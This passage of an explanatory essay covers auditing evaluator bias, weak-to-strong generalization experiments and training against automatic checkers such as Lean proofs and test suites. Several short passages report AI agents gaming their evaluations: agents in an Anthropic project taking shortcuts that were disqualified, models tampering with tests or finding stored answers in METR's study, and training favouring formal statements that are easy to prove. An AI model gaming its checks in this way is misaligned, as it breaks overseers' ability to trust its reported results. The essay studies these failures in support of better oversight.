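5. **Subtract.** For each pair, take the log-odds that ordinary evaluators prefer the learned policy's answer and subtract the informed evaluators' log-odds. The average over all pairs estimates the bias term. In the two-answer example, ordinary evaluators prefer the wrong answer 52.5% of the time (log-odds 0.1) and informed ones 37.8% of the time (log-odds −0.5), which gives a bias of 0.6. With 400 labels from each group, the standard error is about 0.14. When each pair has only a few labels, its log-odds are unstable, so developers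 should fit a reward model to each set of labels and compare the scores.
6. **Add the result to the coverage bound.** In the earlier example, the best of 11 samples was better than the reference policy by 0.42, and the bound allowed a shortfall of 0.16. The guarantee of improvement therefore survives only if the bias term is below 0.26. Developers should use the upper end of their confidence interval for this comparison.
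7. **Plot the bias against difficulty.** On the audited prompts, informed labels already reveal the true shortfall, so the bound adds nothing there. The estimate is useful for other prompts, provided that the bias is similar on them. If it grows steadily from easy problems to hard ones, developers should assume that it is larger still on problems beyond the audit.
8. **Repeat the audit after each round of training.** Comparing evaluators' error rates on the old and new policies' wrong answers to the same problems shows whether training has made mistakes harder to spot. If the rate has risen, collecting more of the same labels will reinforce the problem. Developers should first give evaluators more time, show them outcomes, or penalize the specific bias that the audit has found.

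## Training a model that is stronger than its evaluators

The bias derivation in the previous section assumed that training reproduces whatever reward the labels imply, including the evaluators' mistakes. A capable model may not reproduce those mistakes. If it has already learned from pretraining what a valid proof looks like, labels that favour valid proofs most of the time may be enough to teach it to prefer valid proofs, which it can recognize more reliably than the evaluators.

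Weak-to-strong generalization is a model's ability to outperform the weaker supervisor that trained it (Burns, Izmailov et al., *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). This ability matters for the step from 3 to 4 because a model that overcame its evaluators' mistakes on work they can't judge would be a counterexample to conclusion 4.

### The experiment and its results for reward models

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, replaced the human evaluators with a small model and the beyond-human system with a large one.

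1. They fine-tuned a small model, the *teacher*, on true labels and had it label new examples.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the *student*, on the teacher's labels alone.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

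If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that matches its teacher scores 0.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. For the smallest teacher and largest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80% after adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was only slightly smaller, but almost none of it when the teacher was tiny.

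The third task, predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people preferred, bears most directly on preference data and gave the worst results. The student usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. For example, if the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that recovers 10% of the gap reaches 62%.

Burns and colleagues raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points by training the student to predict the text of the replies before using any preference labels. Stopping the training at the best moment brought the total to about 30–40%, but they found that moment by checking against true labels, so it isn't a usable method. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next, helped in chess but not with reward models.

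These figures measure how accurately the student ranks replies. Burns and colleagues did not optimize a policy against the resulting reward models, so the experiment does not show whether the remaining errors would lead to overoptimization.

### Misfit and the errors a student inherits

After training, the student still disagrees with some of the teacher's labels. Theorists call the size of this disagreement the *misfit*. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates it to the student's true error, measuring both as average squared differences:

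$$\text{student error} \;\le\; \text{teacher error} - \text{misfit} + \epsilon$$

If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit is 0.08 and the remainder $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.13.

Failing to fit the labels helps because the teacher's error has a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. A student that fits the labels as closely as possible copies the first part and drops the second. The two parts are the legs of a right triangle whose hypotenuse is the teacher's error. If their squared sizes are 0.12 and 0.08, the teacher's squared error is 0.20, the student's is 0.12, and the misfit is 0.08. The remainder allows for a finite number of labels and for a truth that the student can represent only approximately.

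A student that can represent all of the teacher's error will copy it, so the misfit is zero and the student's error stays at 0.20. In the earlier example with two answers, evaluators overrated the persuasive wrong answer by 0.6. A student that represents persuasiveness as a feature can fit those labels exactly, so it learns to prefer the wrong answer too. Greater ability therefore both helps and hurts, because a stronger student can represent both the truth and the evaluators' biases more accurately.

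The surviving errors are also the ones with a pattern the student can learn, and a policy can learn to exploit such patterns. A fall in average error from 0.20 to 0.13 doesn't mean the bias term in the coverage bound has shrunk by a third.

The first proof required a convex set of possible students, meaning that any blend of two students in the set is also in the set. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification and showed that blends of $k$ strong models can replace the convex set, with an error that shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) dropped both convexity and the assumption that some student matches the truth. Its result holds on average over the randomness in training and gives a formula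 for the remainder. For squared error, the remainder is twice the student's root-mean-square error multiplied by its root-mean-square distance from the average of the teachers that could have produced it. In the numerical example, a remainder of 0.01 requires that distance to be about 0.014.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the gain

Developers can measure the misfit because it involves only the teacher's labels and the student's predictions, but the remainder depends on the truth. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two possible worlds with the same inputs, teacher's labels and student's predictions.

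| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Effect of training on the teacher's labels | Worse by 1 | Better by 3 |

This student cannot represent part of the truth. In the first world, the teacher has that part right and the student loses it, so the remainder is 2. In the second, the teacher has it wrong and the student improves by dropping it, so the remainder is −2. Without true labels, every method of deciding whether the student has improved on its teacher is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, no matter how much unlabelled data it uses.

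The same analysis affects the choice of evaluators. Li and Cai give two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest error. An evaluator who makes many mistakes that the student can't copy may therefore be more useful than one who makes fewer mistakes that it can copy.

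A modest number of true labels can settle the choice. For $m$ evaluators, the number of labels needed grows with the number of unresolved differences between the students they would produce, which is at most $m-1$, and not with the size of the student's representation. These results assume a linear student, so for language models they serve as a warning rather than a training procedure.

### Too many labels

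In the coverage bounds, more labels always tighten the guarantee, but a student learning from a flawed teacher can get worse with more labels because they give it enough information to copy the teacher's flaws. Burns and colleagues observe that a student with unlimited data should imitate its teacher perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

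Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find a similar pattern in a small neural network with plentiful data. They prove that the student can reach almost zero true error while still disagreeing with some of the teacher's labels. In their experiments, training the student until it matched every label raised its error back to nearly the teacher's level.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the student no structural advantage over the teacher. Both are linear models with the same features and the same training rule, and neither stops early. If the models have 1,000 parameters, 1,000 of the teacher's predictions are normally enough to determine the teacher exactly, and the student becomes a copy. With fewer predictions, the student can reproduce only part of the teacher, and it does better than the teacher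 if the part it misses contains more noise than signal. With too few, it misses most of the signal as well. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate the range in which the student outperforms the teacher, which can consist of two separate intervals.

They also study students with more features than their teachers. In some cases the number of labels still has to stay within a range, while in others more labels help once the student has enough features. Developers therefore can't know in advance whether another batch of labels from the same evaluators will help, so they have to check the result against some true answers.

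### Different examples, different errors

The examples that the teacher labels also matter. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers data in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. For example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak classifier may rely on the background. Exceptions, such as a cow in a desert, form a minority group.

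In the linear model, a student given enough labels always outperforms its teacher if this minority is equally common in the teacher's training data and the data the teacher labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the squared difference grows. A change from 10% to 20% gives a squared difference of 0.01, while a change from 10% to 50% gives 0.16. Experiments with image classifiers supported the theory. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved results across ten teacher-student pairs and did not require identifying the minority.

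Human evaluators learn to judge answers on ordinary work. If a confident tone usually accompanies a correct answer there but does so less often in work beyond human ability, evaluators may trust confident answers too much.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested reward models directly. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training teacher and student on one dataset and testing them on the others in the same category. The teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students 8 billion. One student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on that dataset, but by only 0.52 points on another. A student trained on a different dataset with the confidence term had a PGR of 1,537% at home and did slightly worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data. (A figure that large means that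 teacher and ceiling were almost equally accurate, so a tiny gain counted as many times the gap.)

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning replaces broadly useful features with ones specific to the training data. They therefore add a penalty when the student's internal representations move away from those of the pretrained model. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained this way still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset, despite a small gain on the dataset it was trained on.

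### Learning when to trust the teacher

Developers can also discard labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether its answer was correct. They trained it on questions with known answers, applied it to other question sets, and kept only the labels it rated most trustworthy.

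The table shows one result for general-knowledge questions. The teacher had 1 billion parameters and the student had 13 billion. The teacher's accuracy was 43.1%.

| Training of the student | Accuracy | Share of the gain from true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
| Randomly chosen teacher labels | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| Trusted teacher labels | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

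The student was far better than its teacher before any training, so it would have a PGR of 81% even if it learned nothing. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement over the untrained student, which shows the labels' contribution much more clearly. By that measure, filtering made a large difference. On competition mathematics, where the teacher solved only about 4% of the test problems, trusted labels gave a 4-billion-parameter student 92.5% of the gain from true labels, compared with 72.5% for unfiltered labels.

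The method needs known answers for a related set of questions. It worked across question sets of the same type but was less reliable when the type of task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. None of the tasks involved preferences. Developers also don't have access to a human evaluator's internal activations, so they would have to predict human errors from something else, such as the time spent on a comparison or the evaluator's stated confidence.

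### A laboratory result from 2026

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) describes a project at Anthropic that recovered nearly the whole gap on preference data. A model with half a billion parameters labelled chat preferences to train a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing methods and running experiments, and reached 0.97. The test included data from sources that neither model had trained on.

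A recovery of 0.97 is far better than the 10% of the original experiment, but how the agents found their methods limits what this result shows. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score computed from hidden true labels each time. No such score would exist for work that nobody can judge. The agents also looked for shortcuts. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually correct and used that instead of the teacher. In programming, one ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers say they detected and disqualified these entries.

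According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method from the chat task also achieved a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in programming.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own preference data. The method had scored 0.78 in the original setting, but here it raised accuracy by only half a percentage point, which was within the noise. It corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the untrained student's judgement, which was too weak on the production data to correct much. The researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting that judgement would help. The Claude Sonnet 4 test is the only reported attempt at production scale, and near-complete recovery has been shown for only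 one pair of small models.

### What the analogy supports

The experiments refute a simple version of conclusion 4, that a model can never be more accurate than its training labels. But none of them produced a system that outperforms humans and was aligned through preferences. In every case, people knew the right answers and used them at several points in the research.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against true labels many times during development, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. True labels also trained the trust function and guided the Claude agents. Developers could obtain some true labels for long proofs or programs by giving experts enough time. Without such labels, as with advice on an institution that should last fifty years, they could not compute the ceiling, select a method or tell when to stop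 training.

The teacher's errors may also be unrepresentative of human errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, which is encouraging. But those students had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and had never learned to imitate small language models. A future system will probably be very good at predicting what a human evaluator would say, so by the misfit argument it could copy human errors more completely than these students copied their teachers' errors.

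Another difference is that the students' pretraining data probably included many of the tasks, or similar ones. The labels only had to draw out knowledge that people had already written down, and knowledge beyond what any person has written may be harder to draw out. In one experiment that partly addresses this concern, AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled pictures for a student built on a model that had learned from images without labels. The student became much more accurate than AlexNet, so it didn't need to have seen the answers in pretraining. But people can easily recognize the objects in those pictures.

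The low recovery on preferences may have a similar explanation. A model can learn from many sources whether a program works, but what a particular group of people would prefer after careful thought depends partly on those people. If the student hasn't already learned what they would prefer, flawed labels may be its only evidence. Burns and colleagues leave the cause of the poor result open.

A closer test would use people as the teachers. Burns and colleagues suggest having schoolchildren of about eight or nine supervise strong models. Developers could also have adults label difficult answers under time pressure and treat experts' unhurried judgements as correct. If the student models recovered much of the performance gap in these tests, the objection about human errors would be much weaker.

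### How a failure would show

Reward models are usually checked by their accuracy on held-out evaluator labels, so a model scores higher if it copies the evaluators' mistakes. If evaluators are wrong on 20% of pairs, a model that copies them perfectly scores 100%, while one that is always right scores 80%. Developers who keep the version with the highest score will therefore tend to keep one that imitates the evaluators. In the language tasks, Burns and colleagues lost about 10 percentage points of performance gap recovered (PGR) by choosing when to stop training with the teacher's labels instead of true ones.

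Experts can compare the student's accuracy with the evaluators' using a much smaller sample if they check only pairs on which the two disagree, rather than random pairs. Either the student or the evaluators are right on each of these pairs, so the student is more accurate overall if it is right on more than half of them. Suppose the two disagree on 10% of all pairs, and experts check 100 of those disagreements. If the student is right on 65, it is about three percentage points more accurate than the evaluators, and this lead is three times the sampling error.

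This check can't find mistakes that the student and evaluators share, so experts also need to examine some pairs on which the two agree, especially those the student scores most confidently. If the student repeats nearly all of the evaluators' known mistakes, it has learned to predict the evaluators. If it repeats more of them as training continues, developers should stop earlier or use fewer labels.

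Developers should run the same checks on unfamiliar kinds of work and on the hardest tasks for which experts can still establish the correct answer. A student that corrects its evaluators on familiar data but repeats their mistakes elsewhere has the weakness that Le and colleagues found. On tasks too hard for the experts, a student that disagrees with its evaluators may have surpassed them or may have learned something false, and nobody can tell which from the labels.

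## Replacing preference labels with automatic checks

A program can sometimes settle who is right when preference labels cannot. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what people think of it, and a test suite does roughly the same for a computer program. A *checkable reward* is a reward that such a program computes. Developers who train on checkable rewards may not need preference data for those tasks, and so may not need to worry about its coverage.

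### Training against a checker

This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the checker returns 1 if the model's final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. A common form of training repeats five steps.

1. Take a problem and sample several answers from the current policy, say eight.
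2. Run the checker on each answer. Suppose two pass.
3. Subtract the group's average score, 0.25, from each score. The two correct answers now have 0.75 and the six wrong ones have −0.25.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that answers with positive numbers become likelier and the others become less likely, sometimes with a KL penalty.
5. Move to the next problem and sample from the updated policy.

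An automatic checker scores each answer directly, so there are no human comparisons and no fitted reward that could be wrong about uncovered answers. A correct checker gives the right score even to an answer that the reference policy would produce once in a trillion samples, so there is no uncertainty about the reward to justify pessimism. The bias term is also zero, because a persuasive wrong answer scores 0 like any other wrong answer.

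Automatic checks also make it simpler to certify a trained policy. If the policy solves 900 of 1,000 fresh problems, its true success rate on problems of that kind is above 88%, with 95% confidence, however far it has moved from the reference policy. Users can also run the checker on each answer and discard the failures.

### From board games to research mathematics

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The rules of each game determined who had won, so it needed no human games and no human judgement of its moves, and it became far stronger than any human player. DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the same idea to mathematics by searching for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical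 Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language.

In 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the year's six olympiad problems, writing its proofs in ordinary prose. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, three former olympiad winners graded the proofs, so the result depended on human judges.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, an open question about whether smooth fluid motion can break down. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model then formalized it in Lean in 17 hours. Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest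 problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The collection includes claimed proofs of famous conjectures, but mathematicians had not confirmed these proofs when International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* appeared.

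Lean proofs covered about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the remaining results could contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that this was not an endorsement of the proofs.

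The formalized results are good evidence that a model can produce answers that a program can check but people would struggle to judge unaided. They are weaker evidence about training, because the release documents only the results and doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from checkable rewards.

### Coverage as a condition on search

A checker can score any answer, but only after the model has produced it. In the training steps above, if all eight answers fail, each score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Foster and colleagues' bounds describe the same obstacle for exploration with preference labels.

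Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this obstacle with the *coverage profile*. In the notation used so far, the profile of the starting model for a comparator $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \Pr_{x,\ a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of the comparator's answers that are at least $N$ times rarer under the starting model than under the comparator. Chen and colleagues prove that if developers draw about $N$ samples and a correct checker picks the best, the loss relative to the comparator is $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, up to constants.

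The profile can be small even when the earlier coverage coefficient is huge, so a few hopeless problems no longer void the guarantee for the rest. Suppose the comparator always gives one particular correct answer. The starting model gives that answer once in ten samples on 90% of problems and once in a million on the other 10%. The coefficient is about 100,000, so the preference bound guarantees nothing even with a million labels, but the profile at $N = 100$ is only 0.1. With a checker and 100 samples per problem, developers match the comparator on nearly all of the first group and fall short only on the second.

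Chen and colleagues argue that this coverage can come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. Their *coverage principle* is that pretraining tends to produce a good coverage profile even when the model's KL divergence from the truth, a standard measure of error, is very large. For example, suppose 1% of texts have some property and a model sees 60 texts. There is a 55% chance that none of the 60 has the property. If none does, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives such texts a probability of zero, and its KL divergence is infinite. But its coverage profile is only 0.01, because it misses 1% of the texts.

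The guarantee still depends on what the training text contains. If text like the training data gives a correct answer to a problem 10% of the time, and the model misses 2% of that text at the relevant $N$, the loss can be up to 20%, or 10 times the missed share. If the text gives a correct answer only 0.1% of the time, that factor rises to 1,000, and even a model that misses 0.1% of the text has no useful guarantee. People have presumably written down answers beyond human ability very rarely, so pretraining alone may not provide the necessary coverage for them.

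These theorems concern sampling and selection. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary and that this case is less well understood.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether training against a checker gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

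A small example shows how both can be true.

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the starting model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. They conclude that current training helps a model find correct reasoning more efficiently but does not extend its reasoning beyond what the starting model could do. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could add new reasoning patterns.

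Training with random rewards offers some support for this view. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) replicated an earlier finding that random rewards can improve one model's mathematics scores. Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. The same training cut another model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 86% to about 32%.

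One reply is that total pass@k can hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it also lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. A falling total therefore doesn't rule out gains. It is less clear whether these gains were new abilities, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time would still fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time.

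In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to it at various points. Without prior supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They hypothesize that the fine-tuning is responsible for this drop because the worked solutions leave reinforcement learning with little to discover.

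Fine-tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments also used pretrained models without a separate fine-tuning stage. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, whereas some of the reversals in Yue and colleagues' study appeared only with more attempts than that. Bansal and colleagues found that the starting model's pass@k predicted how well reinforcement learning would work, as one would expect from the coverage argument.

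*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple, solvable tasks can combine skills into complex lines of reasoning that the starting model lacked. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the effect depends on the starting model, and that training sharpens what the model can already do and may add new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

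I think the distinction matters less for judging conclusion 4 than the dispute suggests. If a model finds an important proof once in 10,000 attempts and training raises the rate to one in two, the trained model is far more useful, whether or not the ability is new. If people could not have found the proof themselves, amplification has produced a system that outperforms them. The practical limit is that training stops working when the starting model succeeds too rarely.

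### How often the model must succeed first

Clay and colleagues tested this limit by training models to produce one particular sentence, a misquoted line from the film *Forrest Gump*. The reward was essentially 1 if the response contained the sentence and 0 otherwise. They also used fine-tuning to raise or lower the sentence's initial probability.

| Model | Probability before training | Probability after training |
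|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, probability raised first | 7.96% | 92.5% |

All four models stayed at zero when fine-tuning had first suppressed the sentence. Sampling more could turn up rarer answers, so these percentages are not universal thresholds.

Partial credit can reduce the number of samples needed. If a solution has five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, a complete solution appears once in 100,000 samples, but the first step is right in one sample out of ten. When Clay and colleagues rewarded responses for being close to the target sentence, Qwen3-1.7B produced it nearly half the time instead of 10%. But a model that already produced the sentence fairly often did worse with partial credit, probably because near misses received almost as much reward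 as the exact sentence.

They then tried one competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Reward | Ordinary starting model | Correct answer made likelier first | Correct answer suppressed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.92% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Correct final answer only | 10.2% | 85.9% | 0% |
| Partial credit for steps | 92.2% | 86.7% | 0% |

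The jump to 92.2% is impressive, and some solutions differed from the one the experimenters used in fine-tuning. Clay and colleagues conclude that sufficiently detailed rewards can teach behaviour that a model initially has almost no chance of producing. Their results support a narrower claim, because the successful models already gave the right answer about 0.5% or 4% of the time. The model that started at zero earned more partial credit during training but never reached the answer.

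The partial credit also came from a language model judge, which looked for five components of a known solution. Nobody could write such a list for an unsolved problem. A proof checker can confirm that each step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asks whether a model can learn to combine skills it has already mastered. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Qu taught three small models the operations, gave some of them examples of combinations, and then trained all three with reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct work on two to four operations. The table shows single-attempt success before and after reinforcement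 learning.

| Earlier teaching | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, no combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, and 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, and 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Models with both operations performed each one almost perfectly, but only one of the three, Gemma, learned anything about combining them. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Qu later found, however, that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, in 128,000 attempts overall. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

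Qu's task is far simpler than research mathematics, and a laboratory can try far more problems than Qu's experiment did. But the experiment distinguishes having the necessary skills from combining them, which claims about beyond-human ability can easily confuse. A model may have every skill that a new proof requires and still never combine them, in which case the checker has nothing to reward. Developers can respond with easier combinations, as Qu did, if they know which combinations are useful.

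Checkable rewards therefore replace premise 2 with a weaker condition. The model must find some excellent answers during training, at a cost developers can afford, but the data need not cover them.

### What a passed check establishes

Everything so far assumes that the checker is correct, and in one sense proof checkers come very close. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions and axioms, so it can't miss a mistake in the middle of a long argument the way a tired reader might.

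However, Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, and someone has to write that statement. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about all flows with two properties, but a slip in the definitions makes the properties incompatible. No flow has both, so the formal statement is true whatever its conclusion, and Lean accepts a short proof that establishes nothing about fluids. Conventions can cause the same trouble. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a familiar-looking formula may not mean what its author intended.

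*Faithful formalization* means writing a formal statement that matches what people meant. People still have to judge whether it matches, but they have much less to check. For the Navier-Stokes result, a reviewer who trusts Lean could focus on the final statement and the definitions it uses instead of reading all 166 pages.

If a model earns a reward for any accepted proof and also chooses the formal statement, training can favour statements that are easy to prove over faithful ones. Developers can avoid this by having people set each statement before the model starts searching for a proof. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a company statement that the same model found and formalized the arguments for ten mathematical results OpenAI announced in August 2026. This makes independent review of the formal statements more important, though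 it isn't evidence of an error.

Software tests are usually much less reliable than proof checkers, because they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks in 2026 found flawed tests, including some that rejected correct programs. Rewarding a model for passing such a test would train it away from correct work and toward whatever passes the test.

Tests that accept wrong programs do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 1% of incorrect ones. If the model writes a correct program half the time, only about 1% of the accepted programs are wrong. If it writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts, about 91% of the accepted programs are wrong, and training reinforces all of them. To be useful on such a task, the tests must accept wrong programs at a rate well below one in 1,000. The coverage condition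 requires the model to find rare successes, and the checker has to be more accurate when those successes are rarer.

A model may also pass by tampering with the test or finding the stored answer. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found in 2026 that its estimate of a model's ability depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the rest. Its score is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluators discard the tasks it cheated on. In training, an undetected cheat earns the full reward, so the model learns to cheat more often.

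Such flaws are systematic errors, like an evaluator's preference for confident answers. They bring the bias term back into the coverage bound, and running the same checker more often does not reduce it. Developers need the audit described for human labels, in which experts examine a sample of accepted answers, especially those that score well on the hardest problems.

### Which tasks have a checker

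Tasks differ in how much of what people want a program can confirm.

| Kind of task | Examples | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | A game with fixed rules; a formal proof of an agreed statement | Whether the rules or the statement are the right ones |
| Partly checkable | A program with tests; a proof in prose; a forecast that events will settle | Untested inputs; steps nobody has formalized; reasoning about events still to come |
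| Uncheckable | A design for an institution that should last fifty years; the importance of a research question | Nearly everything |

A task can become easier to check. For example, a prose proof can be checked automatically once someone has formalized it faithfully. Without that step, checking it may require scarce experts. OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and said their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

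A program can check some aspects of honesty. It can compare a factual claim with a known answer, or check the log to see whether a model ran the tests it reported running. It can't generally detect an answer that misleads through carefully chosen true statements, as in the marketplace experiment on paltering.

Automatic checks can also partly cover some kinds of harm. For example, a program can confirm that an agent changed no files outside its folder. But whether advice does harm may depend on who uses it, since the same chemical fact can help a safety officer or a poisoner, and on what happens years later.

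Automatic checks mostly cannot determine whether an answer does what the user intended. A program can test the answer against a written specification, but the specification may not capture what the user wanted. This is the same problem as faithful formalization, except that user intent lacks the precise definitions that mathematicians can use to settle a disagreement.

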